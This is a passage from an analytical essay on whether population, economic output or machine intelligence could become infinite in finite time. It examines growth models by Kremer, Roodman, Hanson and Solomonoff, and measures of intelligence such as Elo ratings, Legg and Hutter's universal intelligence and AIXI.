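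The agreement between population and the economy is also weaker than it looks. For world output, they tried singularity dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating one from the data, and a power law fitted satisfactorily with each. They also fitted the logarithm of output rather than output itself, so even a good fit wouldn't mean that output follows a hyperbola.

They did estimate a date for the Dow Jones. The best fit gave 2053, and two other fits with almost the same error gave 2046 and 2067. In the best fit, the logarithm of the index reaches about 25 in 2053, which corresponds to some 80 billion points, and only the rate of change becomes infinite. The population curve, which has the same date in this analysis, does go to infinity.

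If population, capital and technology feed one another, we still have good reason to expect them to become infinite on the same date. Johansen and Sornette show this for technology and capital in a population of constant size. Suppose technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^θK^β, where K is capital, and people reinvest a fixed share of output in capital. (This β is unrelated to Ord's.) Technology alone would become infinite only if θ were above 1, but when capital grows too, θ + β above 1 is enough, and both become infinite at the same moment. When one link in such a loop fails, as the link from output to births did, the shared date no longer applies to any of the three.

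### World output since 10,000 BCE

Economic output could in principle keep growing hyperbolically after population stops doing so, since people can grow richer instead of more numerous. Roodman tested this with estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019.

His model allows for accidents of history. In rough terms, the growth rate of output y at any moment is

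sy^B + δ + a random shock.

If B is above 0, the first term makes growth speed up as the economy gets bigger. The second, δ, covers steady losses such as wear and forgetting. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects last, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Because of the shocks, the model produces a range of possible histories, and in some of them output never reaches infinity.

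Fitting the model to data since 10,000 BCE gives B a value of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The exponent, 1 + B, is therefore 1.55, well above the threshold of 1 for a singularity. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives an even chance that output becomes infinite by 2047 and a probability of about 10^−69 that it never does. These probabilities don't include the chance that the model is wrong.

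Roodman reran the analysis on other data, with these results.

| Data | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The predicted date has moved here as well. The median is 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. The model fails badly on some other series. When Roodman fitted it to output per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BCE.

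The model fits total output well for most of the past twelve thousand years, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. The fit is worse for the period that matters most to a forecast. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and since 1960 growth has fallen steadily further below its predictions. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55, the growth rate is 1 divided by 0.55 times the years left, so an economy due to become infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. The doubling of output since 2000 implies average growth of 3.7% a year.

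Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the same kind of model, output rose faster and faster and then fell to zero. But he also doesn't think the recent steady growth settles the question. In his analysis, steady growth almost never occurs in models where output feeds back into every input. Economists get steady growth by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily. Nobody has an equally simple theory of why income per person in the richest countries has grown at nearly the same rate for two centuries, averaging 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820.

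Sandberg notes that economists who model the growth of knowledge have often chosen equations that rule out explosions, and in one case required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time. So the absence of singularities from standard growth models is only weak evidence that growth can't produce one.

### A series of exponentials instead

Growth can accelerate over two million years without following a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a hyperbola and a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output. The best hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for the exponentials.

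One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to serve only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three exponentials and an adjustable speed of transition between them. This version had an error of 1.7%, and in it output doubles every 6.3 years under industry. He thought the change to industry was about half complete, which would explain why the economy was doubling only about every fifteen years.

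The comparison somewhat favors the sum of four exponentials, which has eight adjustable constants (a starting size and a doubling time for each exponential), while a hyperbola has at most three. A better test is how well a model predicts data that were not used to fit it. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version Hanson preferred predicted only 22-fold growth.

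Hanson calculated that if the next change of mode resembled the earlier ones, output would start doubling about every one to two weeks. A series of such modes could take output to infinity only if it never ended. Hunting lasted for about nine doublings of output and farming for about eight, and output grew over a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the last. If that pattern continued forever, output would grow a few hundredfold in each mode, and each mode would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, so all of them would fit into a finite time. Such a series would meet both of Ord's conditions for a singularity. Hanson called an infinite series unreasonable to expect, and asked only whether there might be one more mode.

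So the same history is compatible with a curve that becomes infinite and with one that doesn't.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) separates two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time, and only this type is a singularity in Hutter's sense.

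The type of explosion depends on which work machines take over. Suppose they do all the work of producing goods, while technology A improves at a steady exponential rate set outside the model. Output is then A times the stock of capital, K. If people invest a fixed share s of output, capital grows at the rate sA, ignoring wear. That rate rises exponentially, so capital and output grow roughly as a double exponential, which is a Type I explosion. Now suppose machines also do the research, and each discovery makes the next one easier. If dA/dt = A^(1 + φ) with φ above 0, technology and output both become infinite in finite time, which is a Type II explosion.

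In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy shows signs of approaching a singularity. He used the word more loosely, for a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. In his model, this requires that information technology can readily replace other things. If it can't, whatever still needs people or materials holds the economy back, however cheap computing becomes.

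This gave him signs to look for in the data. On the demand side, consumers should be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest. On the supply side, capital should be taking a growing share of income, information technology should be making up more of that capital, and productivity growth should be accelerating. Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for productivity growth. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory requires, but too slowly to change his conclusion that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI models, so they are better evidence about the effect of ordinary computers than about machines that can do research.

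Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) turn to those machines in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. As Ord describes their approach, they consider AI that can do research as well as a person, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. With a quantity of computing power C, the amount of research labour is then CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this in place of L in the equation for ideas gives

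dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β).

With a fixed amount of computing power, A becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra progress from adding researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and there is a singularity. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential, even though machines do all the research.

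This is Kremer's loop with software in place of births. Rising incomes broke the original loop because richer people chose to have fewer children, but a company with better software has no similar reason to run fewer copies of it. The condition on λ and β is also stricter than it was for Kremer's farmers, because each doubling of efficiency only doubles the number of researchers. In that earlier example, each doubling of technology supported four times as many people, so β could be almost 2.

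Nobody has yet measured the two numbers in the conditions that matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future research both estimating when acceleration sustains itself once the wider economy is part of the loop and measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady, as in any explosion. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, the amount of labour becomes infinite. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and notes that the model isn't really one of an intelligence explosion. An infinite number of researchers would satisfy Hutter's definition of a singularity even if each were no more intelligent than a person today.

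### How observable are people and output?

Hutter's definition requires an observable quantity. Population is about as observable as anything in social science, but its early values are estimates, and they differ widely. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, Kremer's series gives 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette give roughly 300 million. Roodman weighted his data by published error ranges, which grow from 1% for the year 2000 to 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

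Roodman found that published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his figures before 1500. Kremer and Roodman use the same atlas. The economist Brad DeLong, in a version of his paper hosted by Equitable Growth, warns that similar estimates are not necessarily correct.

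Errors can pass from one study to the next in this way. Hanson took a figure of half a million people for the period around 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked the calculation and found that the paper's own area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who was quick to assume there was a mistake.

Output is measured less directly than population, because someone has to put a value on it. Hanson used the output series from DeLong (1998), as did Johansen and Sornette. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer and had little direct evidence of incomes before 1820. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, he found, each additional percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to all earlier periods. His early output figures are therefore calculated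 from population figures, so it is unsurprising when the two series point to similar dates.

Ordinary statistics miss much of the value of new goods such as antibiotics and electric light, so DeLong added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman left this out, arguing that goods had also improved before 1800 and he couldn't say by how much. The choice affects the forecast, with a median date of 2031 from Roodman's figures and 2022 from DeLong's when both series end in 2000.

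These errors affect when a fitted curve becomes infinite more than whether it does. Roodman refitted the curve twice, first multiplying every figure by a factor that grew with its uncertainty, which nearly tripled the oldest figures, and then dividing by the same factor. The exponent stayed well above 1 both times, and the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. The doubling time fell from thousands of years to nineteen, so even threefold errors in the oldest figures can't hide the acceleration.

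Better historical figures can't settle whether a quantity will really go to infinity, though. People can only observe whether it keeps up with a curve that does. The last few decades before the curve reaches infinity are the most demanding test, because the curve then requires growth far beyond anything in the record. World population fell behind its curve decades before 2026. Roodman's model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, so it can be tested in the same way well before its own date.

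## What infinite intelligence could mean

Unlike population and output, intelligence has no agreed unit. Whether it can become infinite depends on how we measure it, and several reasonable measures give different answers.

### Ranking and numbering

To build a scale of intelligence, someone has to rank agents (people, animals, programs or anything else that acts) from less to more intelligent, then give each place in the ranking a number. The scale is ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything, as with finishing places in a race. It is cardinal if the gaps or ratios between the numbers also mean something, as with finishing times. Ord observes that researchers widely recognise that they disagree about what to rank, but much less often notice that agreeing on a ranking would not settle which numbers to assign.

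Suppose engineers build an endless series of machines, each more intelligent than the one before. We could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, or 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Both numberings preserve the order, but the first grows without limit while the second stays below 1. If an ideal machine ranks above the whole series, we can number it 1 on the second scale, but no finite number on the first scale is high enough.

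Renumbering the levels of ability can't make intelligence infinite if there are only finitely many levels. If there are only nine, for example, the top level gets a finite number unless we assign it the label "infinity." On any scale, climbing to infinite intelligence requires an endless series of increasingly intelligent agents.

Even ranking agents by intelligence is hard. A cautious rule would place one agent above another only if it did at least as well in every environment, meaning every task or situation it might face, and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that under this rule no agent ranks above any other, not even above one that does nothing, provided the environments include everything a computer could simulate. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions first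 differ, rewards one of them forever and the other never.

Ranking agents by intelligence requires some way to weigh success in one environment against failure in another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) does this without giving any agent a score. It compares two agents by treating environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. Because "majority" has no obvious meaning with infinitely many voters, the paper uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that determines which groups of voters count as a majority. The resulting ranking is purely ordinal, but it can change with the choice of ultrafilter.

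### One chess record on three scales

Chess players have an agreed ranking, but it can be expressed on different numerical scales. In the Bradley-Terry statistical model, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that the Elo rating, which chess players use, is the logarithm of this strength with some constants added. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

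A hypothetical program gains 50 Elo points a year, starting level with an opponent who never improves. In the last column, a draw counts as half a win.

| Years | Elo points gained | Strength relative to opponent | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in strength, which grows by about 33% a year, while expected score levels off.

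Arguments that AI progresses slowly can depend on the scale used for intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Instead, it reports, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess result depends on measuring strength in Elo points. A gain of 120 points doubles a player's strength, so if each doubling of hardware added 120 points, strength would rise in exact proportion to hardware. The finding is more meaningful for weather prediction, because an error of one degree matters to people however intelligence is measured.

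Although the Elo formula has no maximum rating, ratings in chess can't rise forever, because a player who picks moves at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game. That player's expected score against a perfect opponent is therefore slightly above zero, so the gap between their ratings is finite.

### Universal intelligence

A general scale of intelligence has to cover every kind of goal, unlike a chess rating, which covers one game. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

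In their framework, an agent acts repeatedly, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

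The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described entirely by how it acts after any given history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones, and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
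- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a reference machine, in effect a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter argue that preferring 10 is part of what people mean by intelligence, so their measure gives more weight to simple environments.

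In a toy version with only three environments, of one, two and three bits, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but it can't exceed 1. Every V lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1 because the reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of another program. If the single bit 0 is a program, for example, no other program can start with 0, so that one program uses up half of the total weight. Leike and Hutter add that no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, since one environment ("hell") never gives any reward and another ("heaven") always gives the maximum, whatever the agent does.

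The limit of 1 comes partly from a choice of units. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward to keep the sums finite. Without a cap, a single environment with unlimited rewards could give an unskilled agent an infinite score. The number 1 is therefore no evidence that minds have a limit, and the existence of a best agent matters more to that question.

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes and discards any that its observations contradict. It gives the simpler remaining programs more weight, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward.

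AIXI has the highest universal intelligence almost by definition. An agent's score is its expected reward in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under these odds, so no agent can score higher. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an earlier ranking, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

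An agent can be best on average and still be bad at many particular things. Hibbard (2014) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving software would do better on the road, but worse in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

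No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. A computer can only produce better and better approximations, without knowing how close they are. For the same reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) builds a practical test from an approximation of Υ.

### The argument from a maximum

If universal intelligence is the right measure, an intelligence singularity is impossible. Infinite intelligence would require a score above every finite number, but no agent can score higher than AIXI, whose score is below 1.

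Hutter goes further and writes that, at face value, a maximum level of intelligence would make an intelligence explosion impossible. That doesn't follow from his own definitions, which only require an explosion to go far beyond the human level. A maximum would rule one out only if people were already near it. Hutter doubts that they are, but can't exclude it, since behaviour that looks irrational often turns out to serve some goal well. Legg and Hutter thought it hard to say how a person would score, because so much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input.

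The scores are little help in judging how much room remains for greater intelligence. Leike and Hutter note that a symmetrical choice of weights gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2. With those weights, AIXI scores less than twice as much, but this doesn't mean that the most intelligent agent possible is less than twice as intelligent as one that acts at random.

Hutter tests the argument on two games. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, the most intelligent behaviour is a strategy that never loses, and programs easily learn one by playing against themselves. After that, faster computers make them play faster but not better, so neither an intelligence explosion nor an intelligence singularity can occur in this world.

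Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That search is far too long to finish in practice, so programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter gives the perfect program an intelligence I of 1, and supposes that at each time t before 1, the best program has an intelligence of t. Intelligence on this scale never exceeds 1, but if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), their intelligence follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1.

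| Time | Intelligence I | Rescaled, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible because, on it, a program at t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which differences matter. If I is the share of games in which a program avoids defeat, someone betting on those games might well prefer the second scale, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the program's losses from ten in a thousand games to one.

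The same choice affects an exchange between Chalmers and the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott objected that a series of machines can approach a limit if each improvement is smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out because it requires every machine to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. Yet both descriptions can fit the same series. Suppose successive machines score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each step is half the size of the last, and the scores approach 1 without reaching it, as McDermott described. If we count how many times the distance from 1 has halved, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every step is the same size, as Chalmers requires. His requirement therefore has a definite meaning only on a specified scale.

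Hutter's best reply to the argument from a maximum is that, in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead on the Υ scale might decide who survives, who holds power or who transforms the universe. He compares this to athletes winning races by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak.

The reply works well for power. If each generation of machines beat the previous one at odds of ten to one, Elo ratings would rise by 400 points per generation forever, even while universal intelligence approached a ceiling. If small differences in intelligence had such huge consequences, the last improvements below AIXI's level would be important. But winning a race by a split second doesn't make a runner infinitely fast, and anyone who wanted to call the machines' result infinite intelligence would still have to explain why Elo points measure intelligence better than Υ does.

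### The reference machine

Another weakness of tiny differences on the Υ scale is that they depend on the reference machine. If a 20-bit program can translate one machine's language into another's, switching machines can change the weight of any environment by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

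Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, but never rewards the agent again once it deviates. An AIXI built on this machine sticks to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, so it never learns that deviating is harmless. Measured on an ordinary reference machine, it can score as close as you like to the lowest possible score.

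They also kept AIXI the same and changed the measure. The new measure gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, where the reward is always zero, and every other first action leads to heaven, where the reward is always the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar measure can give any program, even one that does nothing, a score very close to the maximum.

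These machines are unnatural, but requiring a simple reference machine doesn't settle which one to use. Leike and Hutter point out that judging a machine's simplicity requires another reference machine, which also has to be chosen. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but objects to weighting those environments by appeal to Occam's razor. Without some such weighting, though, the infinite sum has no definite value.

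On every reference machine, scores still stay between 0 and 1 and some agent is best, so the ceiling remains. The ranking becomes less reliable, especially among agents whose scores are close, which are the ones Hutter's reply is about.

### Measures that become infinite together

Although much depends on the scale, Ord shows that many changes of scale don't affect whether something counts as an intelligence singularity under Hutter's definition. He calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Elo rating and playing strength are similar in this sense, because a logarithm grows without bound whenever the original number does.

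If one measure of intelligence becomes infinite at a certain time, similar measures, such as its logarithm, become infinite at the same time. Suppose a measure of intelligence A grows at the speed A², starting from 1 at t = 0, so that A = 1/(1 − t). Its natural logarithm, B, then grows at the speed e^B, as knowledge did in one of Moravec's equations. Both equations meet the blow-up condition, and both quantities become infinite at t = 1. The logarithm of B also goes to infinity at t = 1, although it is only 2.6 a millionth of a time unit earlier.

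Other descriptions of growth depend more on the choice of measure. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so researchers who use different but similar measures can disagree about whether progress is exponential, though not about whether it is heading for a singularity.

A measure with a ceiling differs from one that can grow forever. A player's expected score against a fixed opponent stays below 100% however high the player's Elo rating goes, and Hutter's I stays below 1 while 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity. Ord gives another case, in which a narrow measure of ability becomes infinite while a broader one doesn't. The singularity would then occur when machines had effectively solved the problems in the narrow area, though they might still do badly at work whose answers are hard to check.

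### Coordinate singularities

Some infinities in physics come only from the choice of measurement. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of what we now call a black hole. It contains the factor 1/(1 − r_s/r), where r is the distance from the centre and r_s is the radius of the event horizon, the surface that nothing inside can escape. At the horizon r equals r_s, so the factor becomes infinite.

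Physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens at the horizon of a black hole. In other coordinates, the description stays finite there, and an astronaut who falls in crosses the horizon in a finite time by her own watch. The apparent infinity at the horizon is a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre remains in every set of coordinates, because the curvature of space and time is itself infinite there. Physicists call this singularity essential, a different use of the word from Ulam's or the one in complex analysis.

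Schwarzschild's factor has the same form as Hutter's rescaling, with r_s/r in place of I. So the infinite intelligence of the perfect chess program is a coordinate singularity, which disappears when we return to the original scale.

Such scales can arise naturally. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. If a system gets each task right with probability I, independently of the others, it attempts an average of 1/(1 − I) tasks up to and including its first mistake. That is 10 tasks at 90% reliability, 100 at 99%, and infinitely many at 100%. A system that reached perfect reliability on some fixed date would meet the definition of a singularity if intelligence were measured by mean time between failures, but not if it were measured by the probability of success, which would only have risen to 100%. AI time horizons, which measure the length of the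 tasks a model can complete, behave in a similar way.

A measure can also become infinite because it divides by something that shrinks to zero. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks of intelligence as ability per unit of input, such as training data. On a simple ratio, a system that reached the same ability with half the data would count as twice as intelligent, and one that needed no data would count as infinitely intelligent even if it could do nothing new. Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent.

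Physicists could settle the question about the horizon because curvature doesn't depend on coordinates. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent. One candidate is whatever people want intelligence for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be centred on human beings, and Chalmers answered that it will at least capture something people care about. By that standard, an infinite score is a coordinate singularity if everything people care about changes by only a finite amount. The standard is strict because many of those things have natural limits, such as the number of diseases medicine can cure.

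### Surpassing every attainable level

Another option is to define an intelligence singularity by the ranking alone, without numbers. An intelligence singularity would then occur if machines surpassed every attainable level of intelligence before some fixed date. This adapts Ord's description of a singularity, in which a quantity exceeds every finite level before some date. Renumbering the levels cannot create or remove such a singularity, because it does not change their order.

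The definition gives clear answers for Hutter's cases, if "attainable" means that some computer program could reach the level given enough time and memory.

| Setting | Best agent | Could machines surpass every attainable level? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | A simple program | No |
| Chess | A program that searches every line to the end | No |
| Universal intelligence | AIXI, which no program can match | Yes |

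In both games a program can play perfectly, and nothing surpasses perfect play. So the infinity Hutter produced for chess by rescaling doesn't count. Universal intelligence is different because no program can reach its maximum. Leike and Hutter proved, for a version of Υ in which later rewards count for less, that programs can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. A program can store AIXI's decisions for the first hundred steps in a table and act arbitrarily after that, and a longer table brings its score closer to AIXI's. So for every program there is a better one, and the argument from a maximum fails against this definition.

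With ten possible observations at each step, a table for a hundred steps needs about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Legg and Hutter accept such tables in principle, saying that an agent with a very high score is intelligent whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. But passing every level by a fixed date would take infinitely many improvements in a finite time, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero. If "attainable" instead means what someone could build from a finite amount of matter, there may well be a best machine, and then this kind of singularity is impossible too.

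A definition that uses only the ranking also doesn't distinguish a large gain from a small one. Suppose the best existing program scores 0.0001 less than AIXI, and its successors' scores get arbitrarily close to AIXI's by a fixed date without ever reaching it. The successors then surpass every attainable level, although the total gain is only 0.0001. Most people would hesitate to call that infinite intelligence.

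We could exclude such cases by requiring each generation to improve by some minimum amount, but then we would need a cardinal scale again. Chalmers describes a series of machines in which each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. If the first generation takes two years to design the next, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and intelligence passes every finite level. This assumes a scale on which a 10% gain is always possible. Universal intelligence isn't such a scale, because its scores can't exceed 1. An agent that started at 0.5 could gain 10% at most seven times.

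## Infinite computing speed compared with infinite intelligence

Chalmers's series of machines fits into four years because each generation works twice as fast as the last. Without the 10% gains in intelligence, the series would still end after four years, with infinitely fast machines no more intelligent than the first. Many arguments for an intelligence singularity likewise derive infinite speed, but need a further reason to expect infinite intelligence.

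### The halving series

In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, posted a short version of the argument to a mailing list. Computing speed doubles about every two years, which is how long human researchers take to do the necessary work. When computers reach human ability and take over the research, each doubling will still need two years of work, but faster researchers will finish it sooner. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Since

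2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

computing speed becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, on 18 November, and Hutter quotes its version of the series as the most compelling argument for a singularity.

Almost all of the machines' work falls at the very end. Each doubling takes two years of their own time, however fast they run. One second before the four years are up, they have completed about 26 doublings over about 54 years of their own time, which is roughly how long Moore's law had held when Hutter was writing. The argument therefore extends the trend by about as long again before the last second, and by infinitely many doublings during it.

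The speed doesn't have to double with each generation. Ord credits Moravec with finding how little speedup is enough. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years to design its successor, the second takes six months, the third less than three months, and so on. These times add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so there is no singularity.

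A small fixed delay prevents this singularity too, as it did in the model of Li and colleagues. Suppose that three of the first 24 months are spent waiting for a factory, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. The doublings then take 24 months, 13½ months, 8¼ months and so on. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the delay, computers are only eight times as fast as at the start. Growth then approaches an exponential with a doubling time of three months.

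Replying to Yudkowsky's post on a mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected in *Re* that "Computer power does not equal smartness." He also objected that Yudkowsky had not shown why computing power should double every two subjective years (two years as the machines experience them). Another subscriber answered the first objection the same evening in *Re* (1996), writing that computing power doesn't have to equal intelligence because the argument starts with machines that already have human intelligence, and from there speed alone is enough.

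Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, developed the second objection by asking whose work the argument includes. If it includes everyone's, computer hardware should have been improving for as long as humanity has been growing, but for most of that time it didn't improve. If it includes only hardware researchers' work, doubling times should have changed in proportion to the number of researchers over the previous half-century, and Hanson believed they had not. But his evidence concerns the number of researchers, and twice as many researchers can duplicate one another's work, while one researcher thinking twice as fast avoids that problem. His evidence is therefore stronger against an older version of the argument, which relies on numbers rather than speed.

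### Solomonoff's model

Hutter traces the halving series to "Solomonoff's law", after Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined a machine with nearly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He argued that the cost of computing, which was halving about every four years, would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In Yudkowsky's version, the researchers become faster rather than more numerous.

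The model has two changing quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is c, and the computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

dc/dt = Rx.

With R at 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. In the second equation, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community:

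d(log x)/dt = Ac.

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1.

To combine the two, divide the first equation by the second. This gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), and integrating from c = x = 1 gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The first equation then becomes

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so growth has an exponent of 2 and follows a hyperbola. The community becomes infinite for any R above zero. The blow-up condition gives the date as the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity.

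Sandberg repeats the dates in Solomonoff's paper, but exact integration puts each of them slightly earlier.

| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's date | Exact date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

A budget a hundred times smaller delays infinity by only 17 years, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the ordinary rate.

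Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes R equal to 0.1, and the community becomes infinite eleven years later, in about 2036.

The community in this example takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size six weeks before it becomes infinite. At that size, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. At the old rate of progress, it would buy less than seven times as much.

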